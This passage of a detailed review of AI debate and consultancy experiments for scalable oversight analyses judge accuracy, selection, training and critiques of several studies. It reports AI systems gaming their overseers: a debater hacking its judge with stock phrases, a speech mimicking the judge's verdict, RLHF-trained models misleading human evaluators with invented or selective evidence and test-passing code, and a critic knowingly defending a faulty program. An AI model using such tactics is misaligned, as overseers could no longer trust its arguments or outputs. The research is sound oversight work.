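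If the judge compared arguments exactly as the scorer did, the best of 16 samples would beat the best of 4 in 80% of cases. The advantage is smaller in a real debate, where the judge sees the opponent's actual argument instead of the stock sentence. Some questions are also so one-sided that the same answer wins whoever defends it. When the debaters swap sides on such a question, each wins once, which moves the win rate closer to 50%.

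The evidence from human judges is even rougher. Across the pilots and the final test, which ranged from no selection to best-of-16, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. Each pilot used new questions, so differences of that size may not be due to the debaters. Accuracy was lower in a separate trial with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. But it was very similar for these two, even though their ratings differed by 139 points, more than twice the gap between that Claude debater and the best GPT-4-Turbo one. People and models seem to be persuaded by somewhat different things.

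To explain the trend, the researchers gave every debater two more ratings, one for when it argued for the true answer and one for when it argued for the false answer. The first was generally higher, and the gap widened as overall rating rose. By the formula above, a gap of 200 points means that when a debater debates a copy of itself, the honest copy wins 76% of the time, so judge accuracy is 76%. A wider gap therefore amounts to higher judge accuracy, but the researchers measured the two on separate questions, which makes the result more credible.

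The role of quotations may explain why the gap widens. Khan and colleagues tested debaters who could only quote, debaters who could only argue, and debaters who could do both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, since a debater can lie more easily when it doesn't need evidence. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, and longer ones. Suppose that one line in a story settles the question, and that the debater defending the correct answer finds it in 10% of its samples. With best-of-16 selection, the probability that at least one sample contains the line is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The opponent can also draw 16 samples, but none can quote such a line for the false answer because the story doesn't contain one.

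In the paper's own measurements, scores varied more among the 16 candidate arguments for the false answer than among those for the true one, which fits this account less well. Selection can help more when scores vary more, so it could help the dishonest debater more when arguments were judged against the stock sentence. A likely reason this did not carry over to the verdicts is that the real opponent had also improved, and its quotations exposed polished falsehoods more often.

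A consultant has no opponent to rebut its arguments. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which developers had already trained on human ratings, argued well for true answers from the start but badly for false ones, so optimization had more room to improve the arguments for false answers, including by trying deceptive approaches.

There is little sign that selection exploited the judge's errors. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts became less accurate and the link between debater rating and accuracy weakened. If the debaters had been winning by exploiting the judge's errors, removing the judge from the selection step should have made its verdicts more accurate. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged the tournament more accurately when the debaters were stronger, even though the arguments had not been selected to persuade them. However,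 best-of-16 selection moves arguments only 1.8 nats from the original model, so it had limited scope to find arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### A judge that believed the consultant

The consultancy figures for model judges are less informative than they look. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) pointed out that the AI judge in Khan's experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

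If half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, a judge who rejects only 10% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, whatever the consultants argue. In 100 consultancies, that judge would reach 60 right answers only by accepting all 50 consultants who defend the right answer and rejecting ten who defend the wrong one. The measured accuracy of 54% would mean that the judge rejected seven of the 50 wrong consultants and three of the 50 right ones.

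The same arithmetic explains part of the downward trend. Once consultants win more than half the time, each additional percentage point of win rate lowers the highest possible accuracy by one point, and if consultants always win, the judge is right exactly 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues included that endpoint as an extra data point when they fitted their line. This cannot happen in a debate, because the judge cannot agree with two opposed speakers at once, so trusting speakers too much does not systematically lower accuracy.

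In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) met the same problem when they prepared to train their debaters. An off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultant 72% of the time before the consultant was trained to persuade, which caps accuracy at 78%. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to make it better calibrated, so that consultancy would be a tougher baseline.

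Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges therefore reflects both the value of an opponent and how easily one particular judge was fooled. Its ten-point lead with human judges, who were much harder to fool, is a better estimate of what the opponent adds. Even that figure depends on consultants having to defend a wrong answer half the time.

### Beyond one reading test

The title of the paper by Khan and colleagues makes a general claim, but its experiment used one dataset and debaters who could see a text that the judge could not. Readers raised this as soon as the preprint appeared. One version of the abstract limits the main finding to "the QuALITY comprehension task", while the version in the conference proceedings has no such limit and reports that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions".

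The paper's appendix contains the strongest reasons for caution. Before settling on QuALITY, the team tested debate on questions from ten standard benchmarks, using GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, so the judge knew as much as the debaters. The judge did worse with debate than without it on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a good case. The team also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters, and saw no gain over the judge answering alone. They suspected that the judge could not reason well enough to use the arguments. These trials were brief, and the team expected better results from stronger models.

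Another limit is that the debater defending the false answer usually believes it is false, because it has read the story. Khan's debaters had been through training that favours honesty, and many of them gave up wrong positions even when told not to. The advantage of defending the true answer may therefore come partly from arguing for what one believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) separates belief from truth by using subjective questions, which have no correct answer, and measuring each model's opinion before the debate. It found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If a strong model believes a wrong answer, this effect would favour that answer.

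### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the result held more widely. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and consultants, four different judges, and 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three tasks, the debaters saw a text that the judge did not. These tasks used QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPQA questions with an expert's explanation. Five tasks had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth used questions about images, which both the debaters and the judge could see.

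When debaters were assigned sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues gave this result little weight because they considered consultancy a weak baseline. A more demanding test is whether the judge is more accurate after a debate than when answering alone.

On the tasks with a hidden text, debate passed that test for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. This confirms Khan's result with other models and other texts. But every judge, including Gemma, did better still by reading the text itself. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

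| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Lower |

Kenton's team consider the middle two rows the most relevant to scalable oversight. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so there was no capability gap for debate to make up. Of the two judges in the middle rows, one benefited modestly and the other showed no clear effect. With so many comparisons in the study, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit.

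They also looked at 24 debates that had misled their strongest judge. Twelve came from the logic task, and in eleven of these the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. In Khan's failed debates, the honest debater had usually not produced the evidence. In these logic debates, the judge had the evidence but could not use it, so a more persuasive debater would not necessarily have helped.

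More rounds did not help either, as judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Khan and colleagues also found the best accuracy with model judges after one or two rounds. These results fit poorly with the theory behind debate, which claims that lies are easier to refute than to tell. That claim is about debaters answering each other, but in the first round of a simultaneous debate neither side has seen the other's argument. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from comparing two opening statements. Kenton and colleagues add that debaters trained for the game might learn to make better use of later rounds.

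### Stronger debaters helped less

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, selection made no consistent difference to judge accuracy, which stayed about the same as with a single sample. The debater's model produced four samples for each argument and then chose the most persuasive. Because this best-of-N selection is meant to stand in for training, Kenton and colleagues called the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

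However, the selection in this test was weak. Best-of-4 shifts the distribution of arguments by at most 0.64 nats, about a third of the limit for best-of-16. Except where Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, a different model from the judge picked the arguments, which had also weakened the effect in Khan's experiment. Kenton's team couldn't use Khan's scoring method because they had no access to their debater's token probabilities, and they thought the strongest available model would be the best selector. That choice is sensible for finding good arguments, but it puts little pressure on the debater to please the judge.

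The paper's own comparison of ratings and accuracy used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. Each wrote only an opening argument. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On the other text tasks, the ratings differed little, and so did the accuracies. A judge who can see the whole problem relies less on what the debaters tell it, so their skill affects its verdict less.

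All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer. But this advantage grew only slightly with rating on the hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on the others. Khan's explanation depends on the advantage growing with rating. If it stays fixed, judges can still do better than chance, but making both debaters more persuasive will not make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Khan's finding may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

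### When the debater's own answer counts

For open consultancy and open debate, Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts in which a model happened to defend its own answer. The model's own answers were right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Overall, open debate did not make judges more accurate. On hidden-text tasks they were more accurate with open consultancy, and on other tasks only the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both.

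Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the model is usually right. If the model is right 88% of the time, a one-percentage-point drop in judge accuracy on its right answers cancels a seven-point gain on its wrong ones. But the wrong answers matter more in training, because a judge that approves them as readily as right ones does not push the model to correct them. Kenton and colleagues therefore saw open debate as the safer source of rewards, even where its judges were less accurate.

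### Small experiments without selection

For *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran Khan's published code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection. The judge answered 40% of the questions correctly with neither a debate nor the story, 82.5% after a debate and 85% after reading the story. It was right 39 times out of 40 with a consultant arguing for the true answer, and 13 times out of 40 with one arguing for the false answer. That is 65% overall, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%. The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of the 80 cases, so this judge, too, tended to trust the consultant.

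Debate worked in this replication without any optimization, and judge accuracy was at least the 76% that Khan's team reported with best-of-16 selection. The replication used only 40 questions, so the margin of error is about twelve points either way, too wide to show whether selection would have improved accuracy. The result still suggests that hearing two sides accounts for most of the benefit on this task.

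An even smaller experiment used 50 questions from the Wikipedia and general-knowledge datasets that Kenton's team had used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Gemini 1.5 Pro, again without selection, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. Both debaters won more often when assigned the correct answer, but the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for Gemini on general knowledge to almost nothing for Claude on the Wikipedia questions. In several mathematics and physics debates, the debaters abandoned their assigned answers. Claude once stopped arguing to tell the "human evaluator" that, as a mathematician, it had to admit when an argument was wrong.

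## Judge accuracy with debaters trained to defend an assigned side

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained debaters on QuALITY in 2023, before Khan's results appeared, and a team at New York University (NYU) did the same in 2024. Both teams hid the story from the judge and told each debater which answer to defend, as in the selection experiments. Judges became more accurate in both experiments. The gain came from training the judge in Anthropic's experiment and from training the debaters in NYU's.

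### Training the judge and the debaters together

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Claude 2 in every role. One model wrote a long argument for each of the two answers without seeing the opposing argument, and the judge then chose between them. If the judge gave answer A a probability of p, the argument for A received a reward of log(p/(1 − p)) and the argument for B received the negative of that. For example, if the judge was 75% confident in A, the rewards were 1.1 and −1.1. At test time the researchers could add best-of-N selection, using the scoring method from Khan's experiment.

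Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using supervised learning on some of the 1,586 training questions to make it assign a higher probability to the correct answer after reading the two arguments. Radhakrishnan trained a second, "blind" judge on the same questions without any arguments. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 other questions.

| Training steps | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
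|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge who read the arguments is an average over the same set of debaters, which had different amounts of RL and selection. Only the judge changes from row to row, so the rise of 4.6 points comes from training the judge. The blind judge learned nothing that carried over to new questions, so the other judge must have become better at reading arguments rather than merely learning what correct answers tend to look like.

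In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman presented the rise in judge accuracy from 73% to 78% alongside a gain of 100 Elo points for the debaters. He concluded that the system was finding the truth more often even as dishonest debaters became more effective. That is accurate, but a listener could easily infer that the stronger debaters had made the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan plotted each judge's accuracy against debater rating and found no strong effect. He tentatively attributed this to the models' limited ability.

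RL and selection each made debaters more persuasive, and the highest-rated debater combined 50 steps of RL with best-of-16 selection. A rating gain of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of debates against the weaker version. Selection still helped after 50 steps of RL, so RL had not yet made every argument as convincing as the best of 16 samples. However, neither method made a clear difference to judge accuracy.

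In an earlier stage of the project, when the judge was not being trained, the debater learned to hack the judge. It began its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the other answer looked right "at first glance" but not "upon a closer look", an opening the judge tended to reward. RL can spread this kind of habit to every question, since the phrase works whatever the story is about. It stopped being a problem once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

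Training the judge in this way requires correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. Radhakrishnan therefore proposed a further test in which the judge would train on tasks with known answers and then stay fixed while the debaters trained on a new task. The NYU experiment kept the judge fixed but did not test transfer to a new task.

### Training only the debaters

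Arnesen and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model with public weights, that had a context window long enough to hold a whole story. Their debates had two turns. The debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, and each wrote a second speech after reading both openings.

The model first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. About a fifth came from the human debaters in Michael's 2023 experiment. The rest came from Khan's GPT-4-Turbo debater, each selected as the best of 32 samples, so the model had already learned to imitate selected arguments before reinforcement learning began.

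The fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge learned from about 1,600 human verdicts, roughly half from debates and half from consultancies. The labels were what the human judges believed, and about a tenth of them were wrong. This training also made the judge harder to exploit. In preliminary tests, ending the speech for the wrong answer with a line that imitated the judge's own verdict raised an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge's error rate by ten percentage points. This tactic had no effect on the fine-tuned judge.

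In the next stage, self-play, one of the two debaters wrote two alternative speeches on each turn, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns gave four complete debates and three pairs of alternative speeches. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. For example, an opening speech whose two debates ended with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.60, and an alternative opening whose debates ended with 0.4 and 0.3 would score 0.35.

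Standard DPO would record only that the first opening was better. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference by turning the scores r₁ and r₂ into a target probability,

P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

with γ set to 7 for debate. When the first speech is the better one, standard DPO minimizes −log q, where q, the σ term in its formula, is the model's implied probability that this speech is better. The NYU team instead minimized −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q), plus a small term that favours the better speech. For scores of 0.60 and 0.35, P is 0.85. For 0.60 and 0.55 it is only 0.59, so a small difference, which may well be noise, has little influence.

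Apart from the small extra term, the loss is lowest when q equals P. With the paper's β of 0.5, q equals P when training has raised the odds of the better opening relative to the worse one by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. In the closer case the factor is 2. The ideal solution of RL with a KL penalty also reweights outputs exponentially by reward, so in this respect the method resembles RL more than best-of-N. In a trial round, models trained with a graded loss beat one trained with standard DPO in about 70% of debates.

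The team ran this procedure twice, collecting 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time. The first round's model generated the second batch, and the final model trained on both batches. The training data therefore included arguments that the original model might rarely have written, which best-of-N can't provide. However, the team renewed the data only once, while RL renews it at every step.

The trained debater beat the imitation-only model in 82.5% of their debates. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The debater trained without access to the correct answers, and the judge had never trained on its speeches, so the improvement came from training the debater to win.

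A gain of four percentage points on the 433 test questions is about 17 questions. With one debate per question, 17 changed verdicts could not produce such a small p-value, even if every change was for the better. The calculation must therefore include repeated debates or several stages of training. The small p-value makes it unlikely that the gain came from luck in how individual arguments were worded, but the gain could still be noticeably larger or smaller on other stories.

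The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only model, which is a plausible reason for the improvement. The improvement also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge, which was not used in the debater's training. Across the stages of training, win rates under this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with win rates under the original judge. This suggests that the debater did not mainly learn the quirks of the original judge, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share some quirks.

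Some evidence also suggests that the result does not depend on the debater favoring the correct answer. When given a choice of sides, the imitation-only model chose correctly on 66% of the questions. Judges were right on 82.5% of those questions and on 65.7% of the rest, where the model favored the wrong answer. Accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups of questions.

This was, however, an unusual case of weak supervision, because the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The experiment therefore shows only that training can make debaters pass on hidden information more usefully.

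### Consultants who trained without an opponent

The NYU team also trained consultants by the same procedure, with the judge's confidence in the lone speaker as the reward, and tested them in three ways. In single consultancy, the usual form, one consultant defends a randomly assigned side. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads speeches from a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

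Averaging can correct for a judge that believes every consultant. If the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct after hearing a consultant argue for A, and gives answer B 80% after hearing a consultant argue for B, it has sided with both. The second judgment leaves 20% for A, so A averages 40%, B averages 60%, and the final answer is B.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over all stages of training |
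|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate therefore come from the judge hearing a case for each answer and comparing the cases. The other two points come from everything specific to debate, including the rebuttals and the training against an opponent.

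To separate the effect of training from the effect of rebuttals, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give just one speech. In a one-speech debate nobody can reply, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in double consultancy, and only the training differs. Judges were as accurate after one speech per side as after two, which suggests that the rebuttals contributed little. At the start of training, judges were also equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

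The team needed this comparison because its preliminary results had been much less favourable to debate. Those experiments used single-speech debates among 16 debaters, which differed in base model, training data, use of DPO and the N in best-of-N. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the trend was nearly identical for double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). Without the consultancy baselines, the team would have attributed to debate an effect that also appeared without an opponent.

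At that stage, the researchers expected debate to show an advantage once debaters could answer each other or the models became more capable. In the final paper, they added a second turn and measured skill at different points in a single model's training, so that differences between base models could no longer produce the trend. Debate then showed an advantage, but the one-speech models showed a similar one, so the second turn doesn't explain it. The advantage seems to come from the judge comparing the speech with an opposing speech during training.

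Consultancy training made the consultants more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy. The judge accepted the imitation-only consultant's answer 36% of the time and the trained consultant's about 50% of the time. If accuracy stayed at 68%, these rates imply that, out of 100 consultancies, the judge accepted 27 of the 50 right answers and 9 of the 50 wrong ones from the imitation-only consultant. With the trained consultant, it accepted 34 and 16, or 7 more of each.

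When the judge was trained to stop believing almost every consultant, the decline in accuracy that Khan's team had found disappeared, but training the consultants still did not improve accuracy. This may be because the consultants quoted less as training went on (70% fewer quotations, a barely significant difference), and 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The correlation between the consultants' win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o was only 0.51, so they had learned some ways of persuading that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

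A consultant can repeat itself and sound confident whether its assigned answer is right or wrong, so these tactics can make it more convincing without giving the judge any evidence about the answer. In a debate, the judge may find the same assertion weak when the opponent has supplied a quotation. A debater then has more to gain from finding a quotation of its own.

### A single adviser and human evaluators

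The consultants above argued to a language model judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a trained model with human judges. The model chose its own answer and then argued for it, so the setup is closer to open consultancy than to consultancy with an assigned side.

The rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval. On QuALITY questions, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model by RL against one of two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts from Khan's experiment, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. On a programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

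After the models were trained, 35 evaluators judged their answers to QuALITY questions, with three minutes per question and the passage in front of them, and ten students judged their programs, with ten minutes per program. The answers and programs were correct barely more often than before training, but people approved them more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before RL | Wrong outputs approved after RL |
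|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but the programs were harder to read after training and tended to pass the simple tests people wrote. One such program passed every evaluator's test but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program it replaced. On QuALITY, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less often.

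The most serious challenge to these results is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They examined the code and found that during training the QuALITY reward models never received the story, and the model being trained received only its opening. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that opening did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Under these conditions, a model can learn to make its answers sound correct but can't learn to answer correctly more often.

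Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. In the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and asked for reasoning before the answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The improvement therefore required the full story, while the original decline also depended on the older model or prompt.

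The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate evaluators who cannot read everything, but their paper does not mention these limits and describes the training as a standard pipeline. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or train new programming models. The fault they found in the programming task was milder, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen's measurements still show that RL can produce an adviser that misleads people more often, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens when the adviser has the information to answer correctly.

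The critique also changes how these results bear on debate. In the replication of the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The order of the answers was in effect assigning it a side, and like NYU's consultants, it learned to be more convincing without being more informative. Once the model could read the story, it could earn more reward by choosing the right answer. Roger's argument for open consultancy predicts this when true answers are easier to defend and the adviser can recognize them. But the corrected reward model could also read the story, so the experiment doesn't show that training would go equally well with a judge who can't.

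### Training that never touches the answer

A debater with an assigned side is not trained to choose better answers, because the choice is made for it. In the NYU training, both speeches in every pair defended the same answer, so the model learned which arguments for A were better and which arguments for B were better, but not whether A or B was the better answer. Its own accuracy may still change, but only as a side effect.

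In the NYU paper, the imitation-only debater chose the correct side on 66% of the questions, while the judge was right after 77% of the debates. The comparison is rough, since the model had not been trained to answer questions and the judge was a stronger model. Still, verdicts that are right more often than the model's own choices could in principle teach it to choose better, if it were allowed to choose its side. Michael, a co-author of the paper, said in a 2024 talk that debate research had so far made the supervisor more accurate, when the goal was to make the trained model more accurate.

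Assigning sides ensures that the judge hears a case for the true answer, even if the model would otherwise hide it. When a listener asked Bowman why debate should make anyone argue for something they don't believe, he answered that a model may not choose the answer its evidence best supports. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where both sides get an advocate even though everyone's motives are suspect.

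Assigned sides on a two-choice test also ensure that the true answer is one of the options. A model working on an open problem may produce two candidate answers that are both wrong, and a debate will then reward one of them. Michael thinks researchers have barely explored how to judge such a pair so that the reward still moves the model in the right direction.

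## When a prompted critic helps a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which the proposer defends its own solution and the critic is free to agree with it. With some pairs of models, the judge reached much better verdicts than under open consultancy, but with others debate made no measurable difference. In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to debates with assigned sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and compared human judges with model judges.

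Both teams prompted existing models, without selecting persuasive arguments or updating the models' weights. They therefore measured how good a judge's verdicts would be as rewards at the start of training.

### Problems with nothing hidden

Elasky's judges see the whole problem and the proposed solution. One set of tasks is 976 programming contest problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The other is ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must work out the rule that links a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

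In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that they also tried mathematics problems but dropped them because models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. This happened even on olympiad problems published in the preceding few months. A critic that exposes the bad reasoning may lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faults in the benchmark. One test, for example, expected a series of nine days, but the instructions counted both the first and the last day, which implied ten. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks.

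In the main experiment, the critic reads the proposer's solution and writes an assessment that ends by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Both debaters then give two speeches, writing simultaneously in each round, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike the original game, this is a collaborative review in which both debaters win if the solution is correct and the critic agreed with it. In open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

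### Scoring a judge that accepts too much

A proposer that solves 74% of its problems makes life easy for a lazy judge, who can be right 74% of the time by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores acceptances and rejections separately and averages the two scores. With h as the number of correct verdicts of one kind and e as the total number of wrong verdicts, the score for that kind is

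F1 = 2h / (2h + e).

The lazy judge scores 85% on acceptances and zero on rejections, for a macro-F1 of 43%.

The paper's error rates with Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge show what a gain in macro-F1 means. Of every 1,000 solutions, about 737 are correct and 263 are wrong. Under consultancy, the judge accepts 702 of the correct solutions and rejects 103 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 70%. After a debate, it accepts 703 and rejects 176, which raises macro-F1 to 83%. Accuracy rises by about seven points, half as much as macro-F1, because the improvement is almost entirely in the smaller group of wrong solutions.

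If these verdicts were used as rewards, a correct solution would be rewarded about 95% of the time under either protocol, while a wrong one would be rewarded 61% of the time under consultancy and 33% under debate. Debate would therefore give the proposer a much stronger incentive to be right, at least at the start of training. Elasky and colleagues caution that better labels do not guarantee a better model once training begins.

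### Gains in three pairings out of five

The table shows the results for all five pairings. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 in classifying solutions minus the macro-F1 of a judge who sees only the solution. The leads are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
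|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +19 points | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +16 points | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +12 points | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | +1 point | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | −6 points | +1.4 points |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. In the last two rows, the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than three to five points.

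Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On the logic puzzles, a proposer's defence made the judge more willing to accept both right and wrong solutions. When the Opus judge saw only the grid, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions and wrongly accepted 16.0%. After it heard the proposer, wrong rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. Adding a critic reduced wrong acceptances to 18.5%, and wrong rejections stayed rare.

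Extra text alone does not explain the gains. For the two Qwen pairings, the team added a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution. This made no significant difference with the larger judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Unlike the second consultant in the NYU experiment, which always defended the opposite answer, this one gave the judge no reason to doubt the first consultant.

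### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that the gains from a critic depended on whether it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Models are often better at checking a solution than at finding one, but this was not enough for a critic to help. It was true of the debater in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

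In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge gained nearly all of the critic's advantage but little more. With a critic this honest, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's opinion as the label. The judge is needed when the critic might mislead, but these critics were told to be accurate and were never trained to win.

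The second condition is that the judge does some checking of its own, such as running through the code by hand, instead of relying on the criticism. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any such checking. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of these verdicts, whatever the protocol. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarize what the critic had said instead of testing it. No person checked Opus's classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by chance in sampling.

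The data cannot separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The gpt-oss judge was better than its critic at classifying solutions, so checking the critic's claims more carefully might not have helped it much. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out another explanation. Elasky and colleagues still recommend two steps before anyone uses debate to label answers: measuring whether the critic beats the judge on a small sample with known answers, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

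### A tree that cannot exist

Elasky and colleagues illustrate a successful debate with a programming task called "Construct a tree". Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The proposer's program checked only that s was at least n, so it accepted some impossible requests.

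A judge who saw only the program traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, found no fault, and accepted it. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5. The judge worked out that 5 is the smallest possible sum for three nodes and rejected the program.

Both the paper and the team's summary of it credit the critic with pointing out the lower bound. The full transcript in the paper's appendix contradicts this, because the critic had officially agreed with the proposer. In its assessment, it reported no bugs and wrongly listed n = 2, s = 2 as a valid request. While preparing its first speech, the critic derived the bound of 2n − 1 and realized that the program would fail, but decided to keep defending it because its instructions did not allow it to change position. This reasoning was presumably meant to stay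 private, but it appeared in the speech. The judge marked both debaters wrong, possibly because of this reasoning or the faulty check in the assessment.

Something similar happened in the paper's main example from the logic puzzles. The critic suggested that the proposer might have wrongly placed a second copy of the input grid in the answer, but then dismissed the objection and agreed with the wrong solution. The judge checked the objection and found it was sound. In both examples, the critic's text gave the judge something useful to check even though the critic's conclusion was wrong. Agreeing with a wrong answer was unusual, since the larger Qwen critic objected to about 73% of the wrong programs it saw.

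### A special case that was not in the code

The failed debate comes from the gpt-oss pairing. For the input n = 0, the correct output is 1, but the proposer's program prints 4. The critic disagreed with the program and named this input in its last speech, although it misreported the output as 0.

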